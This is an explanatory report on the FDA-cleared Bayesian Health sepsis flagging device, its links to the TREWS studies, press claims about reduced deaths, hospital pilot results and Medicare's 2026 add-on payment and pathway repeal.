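The closest comparison is between 25% for TREWS and 19% for the cleared device. The gap is modest, but sepsis was rarer in the TREWS study, at 2.1% of encounters, which should have lowered the TREWS figure. TREWS wrongly flagged about 5% of encounters without sepsis, half the rate in the FDA study. The cleared device may itself be more prone to false alarms, or the difference may be due to the studies' different hospitals and methods of identifying sepsis.

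### How closely the cleared version matches TREWS

The FDA summary does not mention TREWS or the 2022 research on it, although Medical Device Network reported that the device secured clearance through that prospective study in *Nature Medicine*. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive, Saria said the work behind the clearance included "the deployments that proved it works at the bedside". Those deployments may have helped the company develop the product, but they are not part of the published evidence for its clearance.

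The descriptions of the two versions differ in ways that could affect their performance. TREWS used clinicians' notes and excluded antibiotics. The FDA summary does not list notes among the device's inputs. It does list medications and consultation requests, and it does not mention excluding antibiotics. If the cleared model uses antibiotic orders, some of its flags may only reflect doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis, as with Epic's original model. The study would have counted many of those flags as successes, because it accepted flags up to 24 hours after onset.

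TREWS also issued no alert until the patient's record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The FDA summary describes no such delay, and the cleared device is meant to predict sepsis as well as detect it. If Bayesian Health has removed the delay, the device might warn earlier than TREWS did, but clinicians would have less evidence to check at the bedside. Removing it could also help explain why the device flagged more patients without sepsis.

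The most important difference for deaths may be what clinicians do after a flag. The 2022 study found the 18% reduction among patients whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed on the TREWS page. The FDA summary describes a flag and a list of contributing factors, but no step for confirming or dismissing the flag. A hospital may buy other parts of Bayesian Health's platform that provide such a step, but the clearance study did not test whether clinicians used it or whether patients benefited.

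These differences do not show that the cleared version is worse. A newer model could be more accurate, and physician review may have been a harder test than the TREWS team's automatic rule. But a hospital that applies the 2022 mortality result to the cleared device has to assume that the differences do not matter. Bayesian Health could test part of this assumption by running both versions on the same patient records and publishing how often they flag the same patients and when each version flags them.

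### Monitoring after sale

The FDA requires Bayesian Health to monitor the device after sale. The company's plan covers accuracy for both encounters and individual flags, and provides for corrective action if necessary. The summary does not specify how often the company will check, how large a drop in accuracy would require action, or whether the public will see the results.

Measuring the device's accuracy in daily use will be difficult. A hospital can easily count flags, but calculating sensitivity also requires finding the septic patients the device did not flag. The company could ask physicians to review a sample of records, as in the study, or use an automatic rule, which would be cheaper but less reliable. If it changes the method, it will be hard to tell whether a different result comes from a change in the device or only from the new method.

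The device can also affect its own results. If a flag leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient's organs never fail, the patient will not meet the definition of sepsis, and the flag will count as a false alarm. A hospital that responds well to flags could therefore record a lower PPV than one that ignores them. Tracking deaths or time to treatment could help distinguish a useful warning from a false one, but the plan as described includes neither.

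If the monitoring shows that the device has lost accuracy, fixing it may take time, because a substantial retraining would probably require another FDA review. In the meantime, the company would have to tell hospitals about the problem, and the hospitals would have to decide whether to keep using the flags.

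## The May 2026 announcement and results from other hospitals

Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health each issued a statement on 12 May 2026, but they described the FDA's decision differently. Bayesian Health wrote that its device had received "510(k) clearance". In the headline that epocrates cites as its source, Johns Hopkins wrote that the FDA "approves" the system. Johns Hopkins also called the system "one of the first AI-based medical tools" the agency had cleared, and said the fall in deaths occurred "in dozens of hospitals".

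### "Approved" and "one of the first"

The FDA only cleared the device, so it is wrong to call it "approved." In its decision letter, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, the agency refers the company to a misbranding rule under which it is misleading to present a 510(k) clearance as official approval. Bayesian Health used only the term "clearance" in its own statement.

Journalists often use "clearance" and "approval" as synonyms. Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* uses "FDA approval" in its text. The mistake would matter little on its own, but next to a claim about deaths it suggests that the FDA checked that claim. The OECD's *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the FDA approved the system and that it reduces sepsis deaths by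 nearly 20% "in U.S. hospitals". That figure does not appear in the FDA's published summary.

The FDA's list of AI devices contradicts the description of this device as "one of the first". The earliest entries date from 1995, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, and the agency authorised 253 AI devices in 2024. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, so well over a thousand came before this one. The 510(k) route was also common, as 96% of the devices had taken it when the list had 1,247 entries.

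A narrower version of the claim would be true. The device is the second AI product in the FDA's category for predicting or diagnosing sepsis, and most AI devices do a very different job. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found authorisations were concentrated in specialties that rely on images, with few in many other busy areas of medicine. Software that monitors every adult in a hospital is still rare among authorised AI devices.

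### The first cleared continuous monitor

The only earlier device in the category, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, makes a single prediction, so the Bayesian Health device is the first continuous sepsis monitor with FDA clearance. It was not the first in use, because Epic had been selling one since 2018.

Bayesian Health (2026) called its platform the first cleared product "to flag sepsis before clinical suspicion". In a statement quoted by epocrates, Saria said that sepsis may have been developing for hours or days by the time a clinician suspects it, so screening before then creates lead time, which changes outcomes.

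The FDA cleared the device for patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, but its summary has no figures on whether the device's flags usually come before anyone suspects sepsis. The best available evidence is about TREWS and is not encouraging. In the study of deaths, doctors had already ordered blood cultures for 63% of the analysed patients when the alert appeared.

The company also contrasted its product with uncleared monitors, which it said "fire constantly", often for patients whom staff have already identified or who turn out to be fine. Some hospitals have had that experience. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. But the description also fits most flags from the cleared device. In the FDA study, about seven in eight flags went to patients without sepsis or came more than 24 hours from its onset. The device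 raised fewer false alarms than many competitors, but a nurse using it should still expect most flags to be wrong or badly timed.

Cohen, the company's head of clinical enterprise, said in the same announcement that "missing a single case is catastrophic". No sepsis detector catches every case, and this one did not flag about a fifth of septic encounters in time.

The FDA cleared only the sepsis flag, as Bayesian Health acknowledges in the announcement. The company also sells tools for respiratory failure and cardiac events, and it describes the whole platform as "a single, continuously learning system". The cleared device cannot keep learning freely, because any major retraining would probably need a new 510(k).

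### How the 18% spread to "dozens of hospitals"

The phrase "nearly 20%" dates back to at least July 2022, when Cohen, then an outside collaborator, called a reduction of that size "remarkable" in Bayesian Health's announcement. The company itself was more careful at the time, writing that timely use of the platform was "associated with" an 18.2% relative reduction in deaths.

Others repeated the figure with less caution. In September 2025, Cleveland Clinic (2025) wrote that the model's accuracy and high adoption "led to" the reduction. In 2026, Bayesian Health said that sepsis patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the alerts in time. This keeps the condition about clinicians but reads like a prediction for any hospital that buys the product. The OECD summary dropped even that condition. The evidence had not become stronger in the meantime. The only new analysis, the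 Johns Hopkins researchers' September 2022 reply to their critics, lowered the estimate to about 15%.

"Dozens of hospitals" probably describes where the software is in use. Cleveland Clinic had it in 13 hospitals by September 2025 and planned to add others in Ohio and Florida. The five Johns Hopkins hospitals bring the total to at least 18, not counting those of MemorialCare in California and the University of Rochester in New York State. The total could well exceed two dozen by now. But the non-randomised study of deaths covered only the five Johns Hopkins hospitals, and nobody has published a comparable result for the rest. Linking the 18% to dozens of hospitals makes a single finding sound as if it had been repeated many times.

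### Where the 764,707 encounters came from

Bayesian Health's 2026 announcement credits the 18% to a single *Nature Medicine* study "spanning 764,707 patient encounters", of which 17,538 involved sepsis. No single study was that large. The total comes from the 2022 announcement, in which the company gave it as the combined data behind three papers, two in *Nature Medicine* and one in *npj Digital Medicine*. Later accounts changed what the number meant:

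| Source | How it described the total |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Health, July 2022 | 764,707 encounters behind three studies |
| Scientific American, 2022 | More than 760,000 encounters in which doctors and nurses used the program |
| Cleveland Clinic, September 2025 | More than 760,000 encounters behind three papers, all placed in *Nature Medicine* |
| Bayesian Health, May 2026 | 764,707 encounters in one *Nature Medicine* study |
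| CIDRAP, May 2026 | More than 764,000 encounters in "a 2022 study" |
| MedCity News, May 2026 | About 750,000 patients in studies published in *Nature Medicine* |

The total is smaller than the sum of the encounters in the three papers. The study of deaths began with 590,736 monitored encounters and the adoption study with 469,419, which together make more than a million. The two sets must therefore overlap, as expected for studies of the same five hospitals. The third paper, in *npj Digital Medicine*, added no encounters because Henry and colleagues based it on interviews with 20 clinicians.

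Subtracting the 590,736 encounters from the total leaves 173,971, only 40 more than the 173,931 "previous cases" that the World Economic Forum said the system had reviewed. The difference may be a typing error. Popular Science reported that the researchers first trained the model on historical records of about 175,000 encounters, so the company most likely added the encounters TREWS monitored in live use to a set of older records. The sepsis counts are also consistent with this, since the remainder would include 3,858 septic encounters, or 2.2%, close to the 2.3% in the monitored group.

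If this is right, no doctor or nurse used the program in about 174,000 of the encounters that Scientific American described. Most of the others would have had no alert. TREWS flagged 6.7% of encounters in the adoption study, and at that rate alerts would have appeared in about 40,000 of the 590,736 encounters.

The result on deaths is based on 6,877 patients, less than 1% of the advertised total. That is still a large sample, and a larger one would not have removed the confounding, so the advertised total only makes the result seem more certain.

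### Cleveland Clinic's pilot at Fairview Hospital

Cleveland Clinic tried the software at two hospitals and released figures for one of them, Fairview, where it was used for more than 3,330 patients in 2024 and early 2025. Cleveland Clinic compared the software with older tools that apply fixed criteria for systemic inflammatory response and organ failure, and reported a tenfold drop in false alerts, 46% more sepsis cases identified and a sevenfold rise in cases in which an alert came before antibiotics.

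All three figures are relative, so they do not show how well either tool performed. The invented hospitals below could both have reported the same improvements. For simplicity, each identified case has one alert.

| | Hospital A, old tool | Hospital A, new tool | Hospital B, old tool | Hospital B, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases identified | 50 | 73 | 50 | 73 |
| False alerts | 500 | 50 | 5,000 | 500 |
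| Cases with an alert before antibiotics | 10 | 70 | 1 | 7 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 9% | 59% | 1% | 13% |

The new tool is excellent at Hospital A, but at Hospital B seven of every eight alerts are still false, and doctors have usually started treatment before the alert appears. Cleveland Clinic did not publish the counts needed to tell which hospital Fairview resembles more.

Even if the new software issued an alert before antibiotics in every case it identified, a sevenfold rise means that the old tools had done so in at most 21% of the cases they identified. The old tools were a weak comparison because they relied partly on the SIRS criteria, which Sepsis-3 had abandoned. A hospital that already uses Epic's second model, or a simple score based on Sepsis-3, cannot assume it would see a similar improvement.

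Cleveland Clinic called this a "pre-clinical alert comparison" and did not explain the term. Staff may have run both tools in the background before using the new one in care. That would be a good way to compare accuracy, because both tools would have had the same patients and neither could have influenced the doctors. The phrase could also mean that staff counted only alerts that came before clinicians recognised the illness. Cleveland Clinic also did not describe how it decided which patients actually had sepsis.

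It is also unclear who the 3,330 patients were. The Johns Hopkins hospitals in the adoption study each averaged about 5,900 encounters a month, so a tool that monitored every adult at Fairview for a year would probably have covered far more people. The number may include only patients the software flagged, or only those in part of the hospital.

Cleveland Clinic released no figures on deaths, length of stay or time to treatment. It wrote that earlier alerts provided "an opportunity" to start treatment sooner, a claim an accuracy comparison can support. Raed Dweik, who heads its Integrated Hospital Care Institute, credited several earlier initiatives, including a sepsis emergency team at the main campus, with improving survival. If deaths fall further, the hospitals will find it hard to separate the software's effect from the effects of these programmes.

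Cleveland Clinic has also invested in Bayesian Health and acknowledged in its 2025 announcement that it may profit from sales of the technology. The two organisations are developing further AI tools together. According to Healthcare Brew, neither has disclosed the size of the investment. When the FDA cleared the device, Bayesian Health quoted James Morrison, who chairs Cleveland Clinic's sepsis steering committee, as saying that the clearance validated the "safety and performance we demand". The company did not mention the investment there, so readers could assume that Cleveland Clinic was only a customer. The financial tie is a good reason to want the counts behind the Fairview figures, though it does not make the figures wrong.

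### MemorialCare and Rochester

James Leo, chief medical officer of MemorialCare's Physician Society, gave MedCity News the health system's results in May 2026. He said that the software was more than twice as sensitive as the previous tool and that clinicians now receive far fewer alerts. He also said that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engage with a flag, and that patients receive antibiotics in half the time when clinicians engage within an hour. Leo put adoption in the emergency department at 90%.

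Leo did not identify the previous tool, but it must have caught fewer than half of sepsis cases, since the new software could not otherwise double its sensitivity. If the new software performs there as it did in the FDA study, the old tool caught fewer than 40%.

The figure for deaths is close to the 3.34 points in the Johns Hopkins study, but this does not necessarily confirm the result at another health system, because the same confounding could have produced both numbers. Leo described the same kind of comparison, between patients whose clinicians responded to a flag and patients whose clinicians did not. Leo gave no death rates or patient numbers and did not mention any adjustment for how ill the patients were.

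High adoption also leaves few patients for comparison. Suppose MemorialCare had flagged 1,000 patients with sepsis and clinicians had engaged with 900 of the flags. If 14.6% of those 900 patients died, and 18.2% of the other 100, mortality would be 3.6 points lower with engagement, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 points higher to more than 11 points lower. With the same split, the hospitals would need almost 5,000 flagged patients with sepsis to distinguish a difference of this size from chance. The few patients whose flags nobody answers may also be unusual, for example because they are dying of another illness and doctors have moved to comfort care.

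MemorialCare also reorganised its sepsis care when it introduced the software. Bayesian Health's team met staff from the emergency departments, wards, intensive care units and quality team to find weak points, and together they designed new procedures that clinicians approved before the launch. These changes were probably good for patients, but any improvement since the launch may be due as much to the new procedures as to the algorithm.

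The University of Rochester has released no figures. Its chief digital and information officer, Gregg Nicandri, said in Bayesian Health's announcement that clinicians had evaluated several sepsis tools and were finding that the company's tool gave early and accurate warnings. No published study has compared the Bayesian Health device directly with its competitors, so if Rochester tested the tools on the same patients, it would be useful to publish the results.

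All of these results come from press statements or interviews, and as of December 2026 none of the three health systems appears to have published them in a peer-reviewed journal. The study for the FDA remains the most detailed account of the commercial product. Buyers still depend on the Johns Hopkins research from 2018 to 2020 for evidence of the product's effect on patients.

### What clinicians' actions contribute

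Saria called clearance "only the floor" and does not present it as proof that the product saves lives. She told Healthcare Brew that the company can "only produce outcomes when clinicians trust the system and act on it". She thinks clearance helps build that trust by showing that a tool works in varied settings. She told MedCity News that every AI tool that affects patient care should face this kind of scrutiny, whether or not the law requires it, and said that Bayesian Health had chosen to run large studies before selling widely.

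Outside observers mostly agree that clinicians' response is important. Asher Perzigian, who leads clinical and care delivery work at the consultancy Accenture, told Healthcare Brew that even a highly accurate system may disappoint if staff are overwhelmed by alerts, doubt the recommendations or cannot easily act on them. Mirugwe similarly emphasizes clinicians' part in designing TREWS.

Few AI devices have evidence beyond the minimum Saria described. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports on a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised devices. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. The evidence on sepsis alerts is somewhat better. In the review by Al-Juhani and colleagues, three of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care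 examined what happened to patients or their treatment, and one of those three was about TREWS. Bayesian Health's 2022 research is open to serious objections, but most makers of AI devices have no comparable evidence.

If, as Saria argues, the benefit depends on clinicians acting, a hospital with different staffing or habits may not get the same 18%. A company could also use this argument to blame any disappointing result on clinicians who did not respond. Hospitals can avoid this by judging the product on results for every patient it monitored, including those whose flags staff ignored.

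MemorialCare could use its own records to start testing whether responding to flags prevents deaths. If a response prevents 3.6 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis, and clinicians respond to 90% of flags, there should be about 3.2 fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients with sepsis than if staff had never seen the flags. The health system could run the software on records from before the launch, find the patients with sepsis it would have flagged, and compare their death rate with that of flagged patients with sepsis since the launch. This comparison would not depend on which clinicians chose to respond, but the earlier patients would be an imperfect control group because care changes over the years and MemorialCare redesigned its procedures when it launched the software.

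## Medicare payment and the debate over outcome evidence, 2026

On 1 October 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying hospitals up to $61.84 extra per stay for using the Sepsis Flagging Device. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approved the payment without assessing whether the device improves patients' health, because Bayesian Health was exempt from showing this under a rule for Breakthrough devices. CMS repealed the exemption for future applicants in the same set of rules that approved the payment.

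### How the extra payment works

Medicare pays a hospital one sum for an inpatient stay, whatever tests and treatments the patient receives. The sum depends on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*, a summary of the new rules. CMS assigns each stay to a diagnosis-related group at discharge and pays that group's rate, with some adjustments. A hospital that spends less than this payment keeps the difference, and one that spends more usually bears the loss.

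CMS calculates the rates from past claims, so at first they don't reflect the cost of a new product. The New Technology Add-on Payment (NTAP) covers part of that cost for two to three years. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, a summary from a healthcare finance association, the hospital receives either 65% of the cost of the technology or 65% of the amount by which the cost of the whole stay exceeds Medicare's standard payment, whichever is smaller. The maximum of $61.84 therefore implies an average device cost of about $95 per case.

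The invented stays below all have a standard payment of $12,000.

| Cost of the stay, including the software | Cost above the standard payment | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| $11,800 | None | $0 |
| $12,050 | $50 | $32.50 |
| $12,500 | $500 | $61.84 |

The hospital used the software in all three stays but receives nothing for the first. It receives the maximum once a stay costs about $95 more than the standard payment, but must still pay the other 35% of the software's cost. Medicare makes this payment only for inpatients, so a hospital receives nothing when the device monitors emergency department patients who then go home.

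### Pricing software that monitors everyone

Hospitals claim the payment with the billing code XEZZXJC. The code's full title, as given in datalabs.health's *ICD-10 Code Detailed Page*, describes a "mixture-of-experts" assessment of inflammatory response and organ function but does not mention sepsis. A mixture of experts combines several smaller models and gives more weight to those that suit the case. This design would fit the earlier work on TREWS, in which the developers looked for different forms of sepsis in the data.

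Bayesian Health sells its software by subscription, which makes the cost per case harder to calculate than it is for an implant. If a hospital paid $950,000 a year and the software monitored 10,000 stays, the cost would be $95 per stay. Dividing the same bill among only the 1,200 patients it flagged would give $792 per patient. For subscription software, CMS reviews the estimated average cost per patient, the assumptions about use and the hospital's coding documents. Applicants can ask CMS to withhold cost and volume figures they consider confidential, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

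The maximum Medicare payment for another AI product, InVision Precision Cardiac Amyloid, also depended heavily on the maker's figures. The software looks for a rare heart disease in ultrasound videos. CMS had proposed a maximum of $162.50, but raised it to $2,275 after the company submitted a new cost of $3,500 per patient, citing the rarity of the disease, the value to patients and the price of computing.

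The sepsis payment is small by comparison, but far more patients could qualify. CMS used just under seven million hospital stays from 2025 in its payment calculations. If Medicare paid the full $61.84 for every one of them, it would spend about $432 million a year, slightly more than it expects to spend on all 16 products approved through the Breakthrough exemption for 2027. Actual spending will be far lower, because few hospitals have the software and many stays cost less than the standard payment. It will also depend on what counts as using the device, which runs in the background for every adult. A hospital might claim for every monitored stay, or only for stays in which the software flagged the patient.

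Most commenters supported the application. Some raised concerns about the device's performance, and others argued that hospitals should treat it as an ordinary operating cost. CMS replied to the performance concerns that the applicant did not have to prove the device improved on existing methods. The agency has not settled how to price such software in the long run, and may consider whether to recalculate the cost each year. In a separate proposal on outpatient AI software, it warned that subscriptions, licences and fees per use raise questions about programme integrity, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*.

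Medicare approved Bayesian Health's device for the payment, as the company announced on 2 September. The decision concerned cost and eligibility, and it adds no evidence that the device detects sepsis earlier or prevents deaths.

### Why the company did not have to show a benefit

To qualify for an NTAP through the traditional pathway, a product must be new, cost more to use than Medicare's standard rate covers, and be a "substantial clinical improvement" on what is already available. The alternative pathway waives the improvement requirement for products with an FDA Breakthrough designation, and CMS also assumes that these products are not substantially similar to older ones. They must still meet the cost requirement and have reached the market recently.

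Bayesian Health used the alternative pathway. CMS had proposed to approve the payment if the FDA authorised the device by 1 May 2026, and the FDA cleared it on 30 April. If it had missed the deadline, the company would have had to wait another year. The CARA System, which helps doctors avoid damaging the heart's electrical pathways, missed the same deadline and got no payment.

HFMA says the device in the application predicts sepsis within the next four days, but the FDA cleared it to predict sepsis within 24 hours. The four-day figure may be a mistake or may come from wording that predates the clearance. The payment is not evidence that the device can predict sepsis over the longer period.

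A product can pass the clinical improvement test by diagnosing a condition earlier than existing methods, if there is evidence that earlier detection changes the patient's care. It can also pass by reducing deaths or complications. CMS accepts unpublished evidence and does not require a randomised trial, so Bayesian Health could have submitted the 2022 studies of TREWS. CMS would have had to decide how much of the difference in deaths was due to the alerts, and whether results from TREWS apply to the cleared device. The FDA study would have been little help because it measured neither lead time nor any effect on care.

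The company might also have had trouble with the newness test. To get its clearance, it had argued that its device was substantially equivalent to the Sepsis ImmunoScore. On the traditional pathway, it would have had to show CMS that the device was not substantially similar to an older product. These are different legal standards, and Bayesian Health could have pointed out that its device monitors patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. But Glytec's Command Center, hospital software for insulin dosing, failed the newness test for 2027 because CMS found it too similar to a predecessor and dated its newness from 2017.

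CMS assessed seven products on the traditional pathway for 2027 and approved three. It turned down two for which it could not establish a substantial clinical improvement, including the schizophrenia drug Cobenfy.

### The repeal of the alternative pathway

The alternative pathway had become the main way to obtain the payment. CMS approved 19 new products for 2027, 16 of them through that pathway, according to *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments* in Becker's Spine Review. The agency expects to spend about $418 million on those 16 in 2027 and about $481 million on the other three, which are very expensive drugs and gene therapies.

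Starting with applications for fiscal 2028, every product must pass all three tests. CMS said it had come to think that its review of Breakthrough devices was too limited, and that patients and taxpayers were better served if products earned extra money by improving care. It also suspected that the exemption had weakened manufacturers' incentive to collect evidence about Medicare patients.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, had opposed the exemption since CMS first proposed it. The commission held that Medicare, not the FDA, should decide what Medicare spends, and that Medicare should not pay more for products that have yet to improve outcomes. Another commenter cited research on Breakthrough devices that received a similar payment for outpatient care between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than two-thirds of the supporting studies met any of their main goals for effectiveness,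 and half of those goals were indirect measures of benefit. The sepsis device also missed its target for sensitivity, in a study that included no measures of patient outcomes.

Manufacturers objected mainly to the timing. A company can get a device cleared through the 510(k) route without a clinical trial, but must then apply for the payment within two or three years, just when it would be gathering evidence that the device improves care. Others said that CMS had produced no data showing that the pathway had wasted money or harmed anyone. Makers of antibiotics could not easily show an improvement, because their trials usually test whether a new drug is no worse than an old one. They use this design because giving a placebo for a serious infection would be unethical.

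The American College of Cardiology also opposed the repeal. Its members had reason to care because, according to the college's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026), 11 of this pathway's 2027 applications were for cardiovascular products.

CMS answered that it does not require head-to-head trials, and that the standard payment still covers a product without the add-on. This is a fair reply to the claim that the repeal denies patients new technology, but it is less convincing for a small company whose customers would have to pay the whole cost. In its one concession, the agency will still let products that had a Breakthrough designation by 30 September 2026 use the old pathway for 2028 and 2029 if the FDA authorises them by 1 May 2028.

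The Sepsis Flagging Device keeps its payment. CMS counts it as new from 30 April 2026, so under current rules it should be eligible until the end of September 2029. Bayesian Health did not have to show that its device was a substantial improvement on existing technology, but a competitor that lacked a designation by the deadline will have to show this for its own alert, with Bayesian Health's device now counted as existing technology.

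### How few AI devices have outcome evidence

The repeal came shortly before the study that Shroff described, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The study covered every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers looked for links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature for published results.

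| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

The researchers describe the 34 trials as prospective, although four used retrospective designs. In 28 of the trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34, and about three-quarters enrolled fewer than 500 people.

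Abulibdeh and colleagues probably missed some evidence, because they did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not fully access some FDA summaries. They also did not compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, so their figures cannot show that AI is unusual in this respect. But earlier research is consistent with their findings. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only six randomised trials among 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023.

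The count also combines very different products. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices. Measuring deaths in a trial would make little sense for software that sharpens a scan, but much more for a sepsis alert, especially one whose maker advertises fewer deaths.

The Sepsis Flagging Device is too recent to be among the 1,357. If the researchers had included it, their method might well have placed it with the large majority that have no outcome evidence, because its FDA summary omits the research on TREWS. That classification would be a little harsh, since the 2022 study of an earlier version of the software did examine mortality.

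Abulibdeh and colleagues use the Epic Sepsis Model to illustrate the danger of weak validation. But Epic's model never had FDA clearance, so its poor results show what can happen when hospitals adopt software that no regulator has reviewed, not a failure of the FDA's standards.

### Pay first or test first?

Abulibdeh and colleagues want Medicare and private insurers to base payment for devices on demonstrated benefit to patients. They propose that companies test devices on varied patient records before clearance, run prospective studies of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then run multicentre trials of at least 2,000 people that measure outcomes such as death. They argue that the present system rewards clearance rather than benefit, because investors value clearance and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not patients do better.

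There is a reasonable case for paying earlier. Sepsis kills so many people that a delay of several years could lead to preventable deaths if the alerts work. Trials are expensive for a young company, and its software may have changed by the time they finish, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. An alert's effect also depends on how staff respond to it, which nobody can learn from old records, so some of the necessary evidence can come only from hospitals already using the product.

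The argument that outcome evidence takes time to gather is weaker for this device than for most. Johns Hopkins hospitals began using TREWS in 2018, eight years before Medicare started to pay for it, and in that period nobody published a randomised trial of its effect on deaths. Sepsis deaths also usually occur within days or weeks, so researchers would not have to follow patients for years, as they would with a heart valve.

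Enrolling enough patients would be harder. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 3,900 patients with sepsis for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 18.4% to 15.0%, the difference in the main analysis of the 2022 study. Across all patients with sepsis, the study implies a relative reduction in deaths of about 7% at best, which would take roughly 31,000 patients to detect. A trial that randomised whole wards or hospitals would need more. The minimum of 2,000 patients that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose would be far too small.

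Such a trial is still feasible. The five Johns Hopkins hospitals recorded 13,680 sepsis encounters during the 2022 study, so a dozen similar hospitals could supply enough patients in a comparable period. Health systems already buying the software could switch it on in random order, as the wards in the Saudi SCREEN trial did with a simpler alert. Patients would get the alert almost as soon as in an ordinary launch.

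Medicare could have encouraged this by limiting the extra payment to hospitals that took part in a trial, or at least reported deaths among all monitored patients. HFMA's account of the approval includes no such condition. This seems a missed opportunity, because evidence will be harder to collect once most interested hospitals are using the device and few remain for comparison.

### What the payment means for a hospital's choice

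Only products with FDA authorisation can receive an NTAP, so the uncleared alerts already in many hospitals' record systems do not qualify. In principle, this gives the Bayesian Health device an advantage, but the payment is probably too small to determine which system a hospital chooses.

If the software cost $95 per inpatient stay, a hospital with 20,000 annual stays would pay $1.9 million a year. If 6,000 of those stays qualified as Medicare cases and half of the 6,000 cost enough to earn the full payment, Medicare would pay the hospital about $186,000, or a tenth of the bill. The hospital would receive much less if it could claim only for flagged patients. An alert included with the record system may need no separate contract and little extra technical work, so better results would still have to justify most of the new device's price.

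Those results could matter more to the hospital's finances than the add-on. Under a fixed payment, a hospital saves money with any alert that shortens stays by prompting earlier treatment. It may also earn more if the alert leads doctors to record sepsis more often, since the standard payment rises with the severity of the diagnosis. Buyers and insurers should be careful about this second effect, because it could make an alert profitable even if patients did no better.

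From fiscal 2030, Medicare will also add sepsis to its penalty programme for excessive readmissions, and hospitals will receive preliminary reports on their performance in 2028 and 2029. By the time the penalties begin, the extra payment for the Sepsis Flagging Device should have ended, and hospitals that keep the software will have to pay for it out of the standard rate.
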